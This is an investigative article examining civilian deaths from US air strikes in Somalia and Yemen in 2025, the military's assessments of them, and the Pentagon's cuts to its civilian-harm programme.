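Four witnesses told Drop Site News (2025), an American investigative outlet, that aircraft circled for hours before the shelling and bombing began. Maria Abdi Haji Guled was giving five of her children breakfast. Mohammed Hassan Abdulle's wife, Farhiya Hassan Omar, was carrying their seven-month-old daughter on her back when shrapnel hit them both. The baby died at once. Abdulle took his wife on a five-hour drive over flooded roads to a hospital in Jilib, where she died while he was giving blood.

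Airwars's entry for the incident also draws on The Guardian's interviews. Geedow Ibrahim Osman's wife phoned him because she could see drones, and he told her to stay indoors. After a neighbour called at ten in the morning, he rushed home and found two of their daughters, aged nine and seven, dead. Another family lost Safiyo Hassan Abukar, who was pregnant, and her four children, the youngest aged four.

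The figure of 12 dead first came from al-Shabaab, whose news agency, Shahada, reported that eight children, three women and an elderly man had been killed, according to DeCamp's *US Launches a Series of Airstrikes in Somalia, Civilians Reported Killed*. Other outlets soon gave the same breakdown, and they may have copied it. Two community leaders who no longer live in the region provided better evidence. Working separately, they compiled names and ages for at least 11 dead, seven of them children, and gave their lists to Drop Site News. Somali Dispatch's *The Guardian Investigation Alleges U.S. Drone Strike Killed Civilian Family in Somalia* reports that the Guardian based its count on eyewitness testimony, photographs, videos and medical records. Al-Shabaab's toll seems to have been about right, although its agency also claimed, without offering evidence, that the attackers had deliberately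 targeted civilians.

The Airwars page *Somali Military Forces* gives a higher range, 21 to 25 civilians killed and nine injured. The victim list in its incident entry has 22 dead. Ten are listed by name and the other 12 only through a relative, as in "Omar Haajir's son", so the list may include some people twice. One unnamed group is the wife and two children of an Abdullahi Maxamed Abow. Airwars notes that he may be the same man as Abdullahi Mohamed Abo Sheikh Ali, who lost a wife and four children, and the family details suggest that this wife was Safiyo. Four more victims are listed only as relatives of a man whose name closely resembles that of Safiyo's father-in-law. Removing the first group leaves 19 dead, and removing both leaves 15. Duplicates could therefore account for most of the gap between Airwars and The Guardian.

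### Who fired

Several forces were attacking the district that weekend. Somalia's state news agency reported that the army's 43rd Division and Danab, a commando unit trained by the United States, had fought in a string of villages around Jamaame. Troops from Jubbaland, the regional state that claims the area, also took part. Officials said the forces had killed 56 al-Shabaab fighters and captured 20. Abdulle told Drop Site News that he did not know who had carried out the attack. He had seen mortar fire from the west, across the river, and about six bombs falling from the sky.

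Social media users disagreed about who carried out the attack. Many blamed American aircraft, while others accused Danab, Jubbaland's leader Ahmed Madobe or clan militias, and one mentioned Kenyan shelling. Some saw a motive in clan politics, since the dead belonged to the Biimaal, a clan with little say in Jubbaland's government. Airwars lists both US and Somali forces as suspected of causing the deaths, and lists small arms among the causes of death and injury. Under its rules, such disagreement makes an incident "contested" and keeps it out of the main total for Somalia.

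Ground forces could therefore have killed some, perhaps most, of the victims. But more than one witness described bombs from the sky, which mortars cannot explain. Abdulle's account has particular weight because he also reported the mortar fire and declined to say who was responsible. Mohamed Abo Sheikh Ali Muudey, who lost four grandchildren and their mother, said the planes had come from the direction of Kismayo, where AFRICOM has aircraft at the airport. The Guardian judged that there had probably been about 15 separate strikes and that the weapons were probably Hellfire missiles from Reaper drones. A marked fragment would make that identification much firmer, but Airwars' entry mentions none.

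Somalia's state news agency said the Somali armed forces carried out the air strikes supporting the ground operation. Somali aircraft may therefore have bombed the town, or the agency may have credited Somali forces with American strikes. AFRICOM's *U.S. Forces Conduct Strikes Targeting al-Shabaab* (2025) announces strikes on 14 and 15 November about 55 km north-east of Kismayo, in coordination with the Somali government.

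The date matters because some reports placed the deaths on 16 November, a day for which AFRICOM announced no strike. But a Facebook user posted condolences for Safiyo and her children on 15 November, saying they had died in an air strike that day. Unless Airwars has misdated it, the post puts those five deaths within the period AFRICOM announced.

The distance from Kismayo in AFRICOM's announcement is less helpful, because it fits both bombs on the town and bombs on al-Shabaab positions in the countryside. Jamaame is about 52 km from Kismayo, measured from Airwars' coordinates. Araare, one of the villages where Somali troops were fighting, is about as far. DeCamp's *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) reports a later strike there and gives the distance from Kismayo as 51 km.

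Based on the public evidence, I think it is more likely than not that American aircraft killed at least some of these people. AFRICOM announced strikes that match the dates and distance, and the main alternative explanation for the bombs is a vague claim by a state news agency. But AFRICOM has evidence that outsiders cannot see, and I would change my view if a strike log showed that all its bombs fell several kilometres away.

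### What AFRICOM's finding means

When DeCamp asked about the reports in November 2025, a spokesman said that he had not seen them and that AFRICOM took all allegations seriously. Airwars still listed the American position as "not yet assessed" on 30 June 2026. DeCamp's *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* (2026), citing an Al Jazeera article of 20 October that year, reports that AFRICOM concluded the incident did not meet the "more likely than not" threshold for finding that US air strikes had caused the harm.

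In that conclusion, AFRICOM neither denied that civilians died nor said that they were fighters or that Somali forces killed them. It could have reached the conclusion for different reasons. Its records may show that no American weapon landed in the town. Its aircraft may have hit the town, but its staff may have relied on video that showed no civilians, which is the kind of reasoning that went wrong at the school near Raqqa. Or its staff may have thought that a mortar was the more likely cause.

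The threshold should be fairly easy to pass in a case like this, because one casualty is enough. Suppose that civilians died in n places and that each death had a probability p of being the work of an American weapon, independently of the others. The probability that American weapons killed at least one civilian is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Airwars' entry describes deaths in what seem to be four places: Safiyo's home, Osman's home, the spot where shrapnel hit Farhiya and her baby, and the area of the Qur'an school, where a pregnant woman had run for shelter. With n = 4, a probability of 16 per cent for each place is enough to bring the probability for at least one of them above one half.

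The places are not independent, because the probability at each depends on whether American aircraft bombed the town at all. If they did not, the probability is zero everywhere. But AFRICOM should know where its weapons landed, and if it thinks its aircraft probably did bomb these neighbourhoods, it would have trouble arguing that they probably killed none of the dead. So the finding makes most sense if AFRICOM believes its weapons landed elsewhere, and it could say so without revealing much. It might hesitate if the truth would embarrass the Somali forces it works with. It may also have rejected the report for lack of information, as it has with other reports.

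AFRICOM holds much of the evidence that could settle the question. Residents describe drones over the town before the attack, and Abdulle said one was still there three weeks later. If those drones were American, AFRICOM may have footage of the houses before, during and after the bombing. The Guardian inferred that the crews very probably knew children were nearby, partly because Reaper footage is clear enough to distinguish a child from an adult. At El Buur, however, a crew failed to recognise a woman and child, which is a reason to doubt that inference. Even if a crew misread the footage, an assessor could still use it to see which building a missile hit. Danab and the Somali army could also supply the times and positions of their mortar fire.

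AFRICOM did not need to enter Jamaame to find witnesses. Guled took two of her wounded children to Mogadishu for treatment. The community leaders who compiled the lists live outside the region, and a Biimaal leader lives in Mogadishu. Drop Site News interviewed Abdulle about three weeks after the attack.

The shrapnel in the back and waist of Guled's seven-year-old son may also be physical evidence. His mother cannot afford the $1,000 operation to remove it. A laboratory might be able to tell whether it came from a mortar or a missile, although small fragments often reveal little. Nobody has reported that AFRICOM offered to pay for the operation or asked to see the boy's scans.

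Residents may have shaped their accounts to suit al-Shabaab, which gave medical help to the wounded and published graphic photographs of the victims. Guled's statement that the town had no al-Shabaab members is hard to reconcile with other accounts that the group controls it. But pressure to suit the group mostly affects what people say about al-Shabaab and who was to blame, and is less likely to make someone falsely report a daughter's death. An assessor could check the names against hospital records and with relatives elsewhere.

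AFRICOM has not said whether it interviewed any witnesses. Under the Pentagon's instruction, assessors are to pursue such interviews to the extent reasonably practicable. In its annual report for 2025, the Department of War describes the evidence behind each case of civilian harm that it accepted. The department interviewed witnesses about a 2018 raid in Iraq, and AFRICOM conducted further interviews for the new El Buur assessment. The department accepted the deaths from three strikes in Yemen without interviews. It gives only a total for the reports from Africa that it rejected.

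As a result, the public knows least about the findings that victims most want to challenge. If AFRICOM spoke to Guled and Abdulle and was still unconvinced, it must have had strong evidence against their accounts. If it spoke to nobody, its finding rests on video and intelligence, which are weakest when people die inside houses. New information could reopen the case, but relatives cannot know what would count as new without knowing what the command has already considered.

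### More strikes and fewer details

The Jamaame strikes came during the heaviest American air campaign in Somalia's history, soon after President Trump's second administration had loosened the rules for such strikes. In February 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a directive at a meeting with AFRICOM's leaders in Germany. It reduced White House oversight of air strikes and raids and widened the range of people commanders could target, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Air Force Times (2025) reported that senior officers no longer needed White House approval to strike targets already officially designated as terrorists. An official told the paper that military leaders had found the old approvals too slow for targets that might move.

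The Biden administration's policy had set stricter standards for strikes outside Iraq and Syria. Just Security's *What the White House Use of Force Policy Means for the War in Somalia* predicted at the time that the policy would change little in AFRICOM's operations there, so looser rules probably don't fully explain the increase in strikes since. The Trump administration also chose to fight harder, and much of the 2025 campaign was against the Islamic State's Somali branch in the north-east.

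AFRICOM also stopped giving casualty figures in 2025, so its statements about strikes now contain hardly anything that a relative could show to be false. In 2018 it had at least given a toll for El Buur that Somali media could contradict. *AFRICOM Says It Won’t Share Info on Casualties in Somalia Strikes* reports that Colonel Doug Halleaux, a spokesman, said short press releases would be the norm until a new policy arrived. Semafor reported that the command had called the pause "temporary", but it was still in force in December 2026, about a year and a half later.

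General Langley told Capital FM that AFRICOM was still very transparent and pointed to its online reporting form. AFRICOM received no new reports in the first half of 2025, but this is weak evidence that its strikes harmed nobody. AFRICOM's *Civilian Harm Report* page, which hosts the form, asks for an email address or a telephone number. Someone in al-Shabaab's territory would have to get online despite the group's restrictions and then give contact details to the military that is bombing the area.

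Outside organisations keep their own counts of strikes. New America, a Washington think tank, gives a figure for 2025 in *A Guide to Trump’s Second-Term Military Strikes and Actions* (2026). *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026), from FDD's Long War Journal, gives a count of all strikes since Trump returned to office.

| Source of the count | Period | Strikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
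| AFRICOM | 2024 | 10 |
| AFRICOM | 2025 | 124 |
| New America | 2025 | 126 |
| AFRICOM | 2026, to 1 April | 49 |
| AFRICOM | 2026, to 5 November | 91 |
| AFRICOM | 2026, to 3 December | 106 |
| Long War Journal | January 2025 to 12 July 2026 | at least 207 |

AFRICOM's and New America's counts for 2025 nearly match, but Long War Journal's figure is harder to reconcile with them. Subtracting AFRICOM's 124 strikes for 2025 from it leaves 83 for 2026 by 12 July, yet AFRICOM's own 2026 count did not reach 91 until 5 November. Either AFRICOM carried out only eight strikes in almost four months, after 49 in the first three months of the year, or Long War Journal includes some strikes that AFRICOM doesn't count. In October 2026, residents around Jilib told The Guardian of "constant" air strikes, which DeCamp takes as a sign that AFRICOM does not announce them all.

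A single "strike" in the official count can also cover many separate attacks. DeCamp's tally from AFRICOM's announcements included one strike for 14 November and one for 15 November. If The Guardian is right that about 15 separate strikes hit Jamaame, and they were American, then one or two entries in the official total cover all of them. The totals are good evidence that the campaign grew about twelvefold from 2024 to 2025, but they do not show how many bombs fell or how many places they hit.

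### What Somalia's consent implies

According to Dawan Africa (2025), the Somali government confirmed the mission of 14 and 15 November and described it as part of wider measures against al-Shabaab. The government gave no casualty figures and said assessments were continuing. The state news agency's account of the fighting did not mention civilian deaths, and Jubbaland's government did not answer Drop Site News' questions about them.

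Somalia's government had let a foreign air force in, and it was also fighting at Jamaame itself. Its troops were fighting in the district and, according to its news agency, its aircraft were bombing there. It had its own reasons to avoid an honest inquiry, which might find that a Somali mortar had killed the children. The United States was in an easier position than it would have been in a country that objected to the strikes, because no foreign ministry was demanding the target file.

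Consent also came from authorities that did not represent the people being bombed. Al-Shabaab ran the town. The federal government in Mogadishu approved the strikes, while Jubbaland, whose troops were fighting alongside the federal army, had broken with Mogadishu and declared itself independent. Omar Mahmood, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told Drop Site News that regional governments were trying to prove themselves good counterterrorism partners to win direct American support. Such a government has little to gain from accusing the United States of killing members of a clan that has few seats in its own administration.

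Still, consent could give the Somali government some influence. A government that asks for air strikes can also ask for conditions, such as the coordinates of every strike, a joint inquiry when civilians die, or access to video of the site. None of these requires forensic laboratories or control of the countryside. Nobody has reported that the government made such a request after the Jamaame strikes.

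The families have asked the United States for compensation and an explanation. According to Airwars, they have received neither. AFRICOM's finding makes payment even less likely, because the ex gratia fund covers only harm caused by American use of force.

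## Yemen, 2025: deaths the Pentagon later admitted

CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, has admitted that three air strikes in Yemen in April 2025 killed 153 civilians. AFRICOM, its counterpart for Africa, has admitted six civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007. CENTCOM made its admission more than a year after the strikes, without interviewing any witnesses, and the victims received no money. Nobody has documented that AI contributed to any of the three strikes.

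The strikes were part of Operation Rough Rider, a US campaign against the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls the capital, Sanaa, and much of the north-west. The Houthis began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023 and announced in March 2025 that they would resume the attacks. The Yemen Data Project, a non-profit that compiles strike data from open sources, counted 339 US strikes between 15 March and 6 May. It counts all hits on one place within about an hour as one strike, so the number of bombs was higher.

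### Sanaa and Ras Isa

The Department of War counted five civilians killed and 25 injured in an air strike in Sanaa on 6 April. DeCamp's *Pentagon Admits To Committing Major Civilian Massacres in Yemen Last Year* (2026) reports that Airwars found a strike that day had hit a residential area and killed at least three people, including a woman and a child.

The second strike hit Ras Isa, a fuel port on the Red Sea coast, at about 9.30 pm on 17 April. Al-Masirah, the Houthi television channel, reported it within minutes. Airwars tracked the channel's death toll as it rose from 17 just after midnight to 38 at dawn, 58 around midday and 80 in the evening, as rescuers found more bodies. Most of the dead were port workers and tanker drivers. One driver, Fawwaz Ali Al Musq, survived, but the bombing killed his young son Fadel and another boy from the family.

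The bombing came in rounds. The local Red Crescent branch wrote that its team was treating the wounded when the attack resumed and injured a volunteer. Friends of Sa'ad Al Salfi, a civil defence officer, said he died while rescuing others. Airwars could not match specific bombs to victims. If the crews knew rescuers had arrived, the later rounds raise a separate legal question, but the Department of War treats the whole night as one air strike.

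CENTCOM announced the attack the same day and did not claim to have hit fighters or weapons. It said the aim was to cut off fuel and revenue that the Houthis drew from the port. US doctrine allows strikes on some economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort, but the Red Cross and many states want targets to have a closer link to the fighting. Under either standard, the drivers were civilians, and planners had to weigh their deaths against the military gain. A Saudi-owned broadcaster reported that the targets included a naval operations centre, but Airwars found no public evidence that the strikes destroyed any weapons.

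Some accounts date the Ras Isa port strike to 16 April and the Saada strike to 25 April. The Department of War gives 17 and 28 April, which match posts from those nights. Time zones cannot explain the other dates, because in Washington, seven hours behind Yemen, it was the afternoon of 17 April when the first bombs fell on Ras Isa and the evening of 27 April when they fell on Saada.

### The detention centre in Saada

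Between 4.00 and 4.30 am on 28 April, a bomb destroyed a hangar-like building inside a prison compound in Saada, in the far north. The Houthis were holding more than 100 African migrants there, nearly all of them Ethiopian. Many had been trying to cross into Saudi Arabia. The fullest account is Amnesty International's *Yemen*, which researchers compiled largely from outside the country.

In the first days after the strike, Amnesty spoke to three people who worked with African migrants in Yemen. Two had visited the ruined building, both hospitals that took in the wounded, and the morgues. One had seen 25 injured migrants at the first hospital, nine at the second, and bodies lying outside a full morgue. In June, Amnesty spoke to 15 survivors on encrypted phone calls through a Tigrinya and Oromo interpreter, and reviewed photographs and medical reports.

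Almost all the survivors described the same sequence. Explosions nearby woke them, and they ran to the gate and begged the guards to let them out. The guards fired warning shots. Minutes later a bomb hit the ward. Satellite images fit this account, as they show that another building about 180 metres away was also destroyed that day. Photographs of the ward show one crater and three flattened walls.

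Al-Masirah filmed bomb fragments laid out on the ground at the compound. Amnesty's arms experts identified the remains of at least two GBU-39s, American 250-pound guided bombs, but could not confirm that they came from the migrants' building. Airwars says a Yemeni mine-clearance organisation reported the same type. Israel also has GBU-39s and bombed Yemen in 2025, so the fragments alone could not show who dropped the bombs. Every source that named an attacker blamed the United States, and CENTCOM did not deny it.

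The attackers had ample means of finding out who was inside. Red Cross delegates had visited detainees in the facility regularly for several years, and one survivor had been there for more than three years. In January 2022 the Saudi-led coalition bombed another detention building in the same compound and killed more than 90 people. The coalition said the site was a security camp, but the UN human rights office then reported that its staff had visited and seen no sign that the former barracks still had a military function. In *U.S. airstrikes targeting Houthis killed scores of civilians in Yemen* (2026), Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that CENTCOM should have treated the facility as off-limits.

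A Yemeni news outlet claimed that the Houthis had turned the centre into a security headquarters and kept the migrants in it, but the survivors said they lived in one open room with no fighters. They are good witnesses to their own building, but the guards rarely let them out, so their account of the rest of the compound is weaker. Even if there was a headquarters elsewhere on the site, the attackers had to verify each building separately. Amnesty concluded that the strike was indiscriminate and called for a war crimes investigation. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants one for Ras Isa as well.

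### From silence to a report to Congress

CENTCOM left the casualties out of its announcement about Ras Isa. On 27 April, hours before the Saada strike, it said it was deliberately limiting its disclosures for operational security. After the strike, it told The Washington Post that it was looking into the claims of civilian harm. Amnesty sent CENTCOM its findings on 27 August, and the command replied the same day that it was still assessing all reports.

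Almost another year passed before the Pentagon sent its annual casualty report to the congressional defence committees on 10 August 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US killed 153 civilians in three strikes on Yemen in 2025* (2026). Its Yemen findings run only to 1 February. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained in the *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* that the department had delayed the report for months.

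In its short admission, the Department of War gives the date, place and toll of each strike and says that the attack was on a declared hostile force. The department drew on US intelligence, imagery and open-source reporting, but did not visit the sites or interview witnesses because the area was "contested". The admission does not mention that the Saada victims were migrants in detention, identify the intended targets or explain what went wrong.

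The Saada entry has an error. In the table the strike killed 68 people and injured 47, but the text beneath has the numbers the other way round. The totals show which is right:

5 + 80 + 68 = 153 killed, and 25 + 171 + 47 = 243 injured

With the text's figures the totals would be 132 and 264.

The Saada figures also match the Houthi interior ministry's first toll, 68 dead and 47 injured out of 115 detainees. Imagery can rarely show how many people died under a collapsed roof, and CENTCOM interviewed nobody, so it probably took the figures from public reports of the Houthi toll. In October 2025 the Houthi justice ministry gave Amnesty a lower death toll, with 61 dead and 56 injured out of 117 detainees, so the Pentagon has admitted seven more deaths than the Houthis now claim.

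The Saada figures agree closely, but outside monitors also relied on Houthi reports, so the figures do not independently confirm each other. The survivors' estimate of 100 to 120 detainees does support a toll of roughly this size. CENTCOM added its acceptance that US forces caused the deaths and that the dead were civilians.

The toll at Ras Isa is better documented because Airwars looked for individual victims. It reports identifying 84 by name, mostly from tributes by relatives, friends and colleagues. Two names appear twice in its list with the same Arabic spelling, so the number identified may be slightly lower and closer to the official toll of 80.

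### Where the other deaths are

The Yemen Data Project counts at least 238 civilians killed in the campaign, 85 more than the Pentagon. It puts the toll at Ras Isa at 84, which accounts for four of the 85. If it also uses 68 for Saada, that strike adds nothing to the gap. For Sanaa its figure is probably between Airwars' three and the official five. The rest of the gap must come from strikes that the Pentagon has not admitted:

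238 − 84 − 68 − (3 to 5) = 81 to 83

So at least 95 per cent of the gap comes from disagreement over which strikes killed civilians, and very little from disagreement over how many died in the three strikes where the Pentagon accepts that civilians were killed.

Mwatana for Human Rights, a Yemeni group with researchers in the country, attributes 208 deaths to the campaign in *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026), published with Brown University's Costs of War project. Airwars had counted at least 224 by June 2025.

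| Source | Whole campaign | Ras Isa | Saada | Sanaa, 6 April | All other strikes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Department of War | 153 | 80 | 68 | 5 | none admitted |
| Yemen Data Project | 238 | 84 | 68 (assumed) | 3–5 (assumed) | 81–83 |
| Airwars | 224 | 84 | 68 | 3 | 69 |
| Mwatana for Human Rights | 208 | 80 | 68 | not separate | 60, including any in Sanaa |

*Trump’s Bombing Campaign in Yemen Killed 95 Civilians in One Week* (2025) gives the Yemen Data Project's running total on 22 April as 158 deaths, 80 of them at Ras Isa. Subtracting those 80 and up to five in Sanaa leaves at least 73 deaths from other strikes before the Saada bombing. The project also recorded 21 deaths in the first 48 hours of the campaign, three weeks before the earliest strike that the Pentagon admits.

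Mwatana documented 39 strikes in the campaign, and the 37 besides Ras Isa and Saada killed 60 people, an average of fewer than two each. Airwars (2025) describes one that killed a woman named Batoul. Her husband searched the rubble of their home for her, and her body was found more than 16 hours after the strike. A military can easily miss deaths like hers from the air, as the earlier failures in Afghanistan and Syria showed.

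CENTCOM is still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen, all reported to it by non-governmental organisations. If it accepts all 15 and they match Mwatana's average death toll per incident, the official total would rise by about 24 to roughly 177, still some 60 below the Yemen Data Project's. The gap would be smaller if the 15 include the deadliest of the remaining strikes, which is quite possible.

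ACLED, a research group that tracks political violence, recorded 131 civilians and 384 fighters killed, according to Yeni Yemen's *International Report*. Its civilian count is lower than the Pentagon's, but the strikes on Ras Isa and Saada alone killed 148 civilians by the official figures, or 141 with the Houthis' revised toll for Saada. ACLED must have used lower tolls for those strikes or classed some of the dead differently, so its total is not a good reason to doubt the higher counts.

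### Evidence from Houthi territory

The Houthis control the strike sites, the hospitals and the official casualty lists. From the start of the campaign, their officials ordered people not to share names, photographs or other information about air strikes, though the Houthi television channel showed the bodies at Ras Isa within hours of the strike. Several people told Amnesty that they feared reprisals for talking. The Houthis have also detained UN and aid workers.

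As in al-Shabaab's territory, such control can distort a count in either direction. Airwars counted one wounded man at the port as a civilian, although a Facebook user had called him a colonel. The user later explained that the man worked in port security. The ban on sharing information, by contrast, hides civilian deaths, particularly in small strikes that Houthi television has less reason to film.

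Mwatana's *Calling for Investigation, Accountability, and Redress and Reparation* (2026) covers 46 strikes under Presidents Biden and Trump, drawing on 59 interviews, identity papers, death certificates and medical reports. To keep fighters out of its count, Mwatana excluded anyone whose civilian status it could not verify. It also left out attacks on military targets, although a lawful attack on fighters can still kill bystanders. Its count of 208 is therefore best read as a minimum.

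Amnesty asked both the Houthis and the Americans to respond to its Saada findings. The Houthis answered in more detail, with figures and a list of the injured. They also denied that guards had stopped anyone from fleeing, which contradicts nearly every survivor's account. Houthi evidence therefore seems more useful for establishing American responsibility than Houthi responsibility. The survivors also had good reason to be careful, since five said that the Houthis had detained them again after their first hospital treatment. Amnesty gave all 15 pseudonyms.

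Most of the people killed in Saada have still not been publicly named. Survivors could identify 16. The Houthis recovered the remains of others but did not identify them. They say the prison administration building, which was hit a few minutes before the migrants' ward, held the records of all the detainees. If so, that earlier strike destroyed the simplest way to tell families in Ethiopia who had died.

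### Who could press a claim

Yemen has two rival authorities, and neither is well placed to demand the target files. The internationally recognised government does not control Saada, Sanaa or Ras Isa. It is also at war with the Houthis, and the fighting has grown much worse since the 2025 strikes. The Yemen Data Project records that Saudi air raids in support of the government resumed in July 2026, with American intelligence and arms. The government therefore has little reason to accuse Washington. The Houthis do have a strong motive, but the United States lists them as a terrorist organisation and is very unlikely to give them the files.

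A third government, Ethiopia's, could also make a claim over Saada. The traditional rule lets a state claim for its injured nationals, so Ethiopia could do this without controlling any ground in Yemen. Amnesty addressed recommendations to the Ethiopian government, but nobody has reported such a claim.

### What the admission left out

CENTCOM said publicly in 2024 that it used software to help find targets, but neither the Pentagon nor any outside investigator has linked such software to these three strikes. The Department of War's report does not describe how planners selected the targets.

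Software is unlikely to explain the choice of Ras Isa, because the port is large and well known and CENTCOM gave an economic reason for bombing it. A program could still have helped to estimate how many people would be there. The Saada strike is harder to explain. Planners may have used an old entry for the barracks, received false intelligence about the compound or misread an image. Software could have contributed to any of these errors, but it could equally have had no role.

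The Department of War admitted the deaths but determined that ex gratia payments were "not appropriate" for any of the three strikes. The Associated Press' *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* (2026) notes that the department gave no reason. It may have worried that money sent to Houthi territory would reach the Houthis. That would be a fair concern about paying the port workers' families, but not about paying the parents of the dead migrants, who live in Ethiopia.

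Two months after the strike, ten of the 15 survivors Amnesty interviewed still needed treatment, and they were paying for it themselves or with help from relatives. Mehret and his brother Desta, who lost an eye, relied on their parents, who were selling their cattle. Most of the people killed at the port were their families' main earners, and the families have since fallen further into poverty, according to Stephanie Savell, director of the Costs of War project.

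CENTCOM has admitted deaths in Yemen before, and then too it offered the families nothing. In *Reports of Pentagon Admitting Killing and Injuring Dozens of Civilians in Yemen* (2026), Mwatana cites an April 2021 letter in which the command accepted one death from a 2019 drone strike and repeated its earlier admission of 12 others. By then, another Yemeni family, bereaved by a 2012 strike, had spent years in American and German courts.

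## The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme, 2022 to 2026

Victims in places like Somalia and Yemen depend on the attacker's own review for an official admission or a payment, because their authorities cannot get access to the attacker's files or do not want to. The quality of that review depends on the staff, records and rules that the attacker chooses to fund. The Pentagon began building a programme to provide these in 2022 and dismantled most of it in 2025.

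### What the plan and the law set up

In 2018 Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a department-wide policy on civilian casualties, and the Pentagon took five years to do it. In January 2022, after press investigations of mistaken strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered a reform plan. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022), released that August, contained 11 objectives and 133 actions, all due by the end of September 2025.

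The plan put specialists inside the regional commands. Some mapped where civilians lived and which services they relied on, while others worked as "red teams" to challenge the assumptions behind a planned strike. Civilian harm assessment cells received and investigated outside reports. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence trained these staff and advised the commands. A shared database would hold every command's reports, assessments, investigations and condolence payments. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 instruction turned much of this into standing rules.

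Federal law requires only part of the programme. One statute requires a senior civilian official to develop the casualty policy and oversee compliance with it. The policy must include uniform ways to record and investigate allegations, a way for the public to submit them, regular contact with non-governmental groups, and procedures for acknowledging and responding to harm. A separate provision, the U.S. Code's *Civilian Protection Center of Excellence*, requires the defence secretary to operate the centre. The law does not require the action plan, which created most of the specialist posts.

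| Part of the programme | Basis | Early 2025 | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Department-wide policy | Federal law | Instruction in force; five of ten commands had drafted their own versions | Still in force, under review |
| Centre | Federal law | About 40 staff | Nine staff by the end of September 2025 |
| Database | Action plan; meant to serve three of the centre's nine legal purposes | Three of five development stages finished | Army stopped funding it |
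| Specialist staff, all organisations | Action plan and instruction | Between 150 and 200 | About two dozen |
| Senior steering committee | Action plan | Seven meetings since December 2022 | No meetings up to at least September 2025 |

The programme had begun to change how commands treated victims. At a workshop in November 2024, CENTCOM described its first interview under the new system with a person harmed by a US operation, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The centre had advised the command on how to interview trauma survivors and put it in touch with non-governmental groups. AFRICOM presented its work on protocols for incidents more than five years old, a category that includes El Buur.

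The rules on paying victims changed more slowly. The Pentagon's policy page still lists the regulation on condolence payments as "interim", and the regulation's title restricts the payments to "friendly civilians". People living under al-Shabaab or the Houthis may find it hard to prove that they are friendly.

### What the inspector general found

The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), began evaluating the plan in October 2024, before the change of administration, and collected evidence until September 2025. Its staff sent questions and document requests to the commands, armed services and other offices responsible for the 133 actions. They also visited the centre and the Joint Special Operations Command, and met nine non-governmental groups, including Airwars and Amnesty.

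The evaluators rated each organisation's progress on each action. They gave credit to an organisation that had finished its part or looked likely to finish by September 2025. If more than half the organisations earned that credit, the action was "mostly complete". If more than half the actions under an objective were complete or mostly complete, so was the objective.

An objective could be rated "mostly complete" when organisations were on course with only about a quarter of the work (just over half of just over half) and had finished none of it. The main text lists seven objectives as mostly complete and four as partly complete in February 2025, while the appendix lists six and five. By July 2025 the evaluators had moved all 11 to "at risk", and the department finished none of them on time.

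Some of the failures predate the cuts. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee did not name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024. The main text describes the database as on track for October 2025, but users who tested it found it unusable. The most serious gap for victims was that the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, had not set minimum standards for assessments, such as a list of questions to answer or sources to consult. Commands could therefore largely decide for themselves how hard to look for witnesses.

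The Pentagon cut back the programme without formally cancelling it. In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary each sent Hegseth proposals to eliminate or shrink the centre, and the Army also wanted to scrap the plan and the instruction. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but organisations had long been acting as if he had approved the proposals. One command had shed most of its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. An official at another command did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. The Army stopped paying for the database and the red-teaming instructors.

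The inspector general gives no total for the staff who left. Other sources put the original workforce at between just over 150 and just under 200, and the remainder at about two dozen, some of them part-time, a loss of roughly 84 to 88 per cent. The centre's own report says it lost "approximately two thirds" of its staff, but it lost more than three quarters. CENTCOM's civilian-harm staff fell to one person. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) gives the earlier number as 16, while other accounts give about ten.

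Funding fell similarly. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that the plan needed $72.8 million, according to *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, a Just Security article by an analyst at the Center for Civilians in Conflict. For 2026 the department cut the programme from its budget request, but Congress gave it $11.6 million, about 16 per cent of the estimate. The 2027 request appears to contain nothing for it.

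### The dispute over the law

The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own instruction, which the law requires it to have and follow, because it lacks many of the people and tools that the plan was meant to supply. The centre also lacks the tools for some of its legal duties. The inspector general recommended that the department write a plan for complying with both statutes, covering staff, tools and the risks it was accepting.

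Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, rejected the recommendation. He argued that the department had met the first law by appointing the senior official, and the second because the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general answered that the official must also oversee compliance and that the law gives the centre specific tasks. The inspector general's reading is stronger, because under Colby's a centre with one employee and no work would comply. The Joint Staff also said the department already complied with the law and disputed several of the criticisms, but the inspector general said it had supplied no new evidence. The recommendation was still unresolved when the evaluation came out.

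Just Security goes further than the watchdog and describes the department as violating the law. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army secretary the same. They may be right, but the watchdog's evaluators examined the action plan, which is not law, and inferred a legal risk from its collapse. The evaluators did not check a sample of casualty reports to see whether commands had followed the instruction. Just Security wants Congress to order a review of the instruction itself, which would come closer to establishing whether the department is violating the law.

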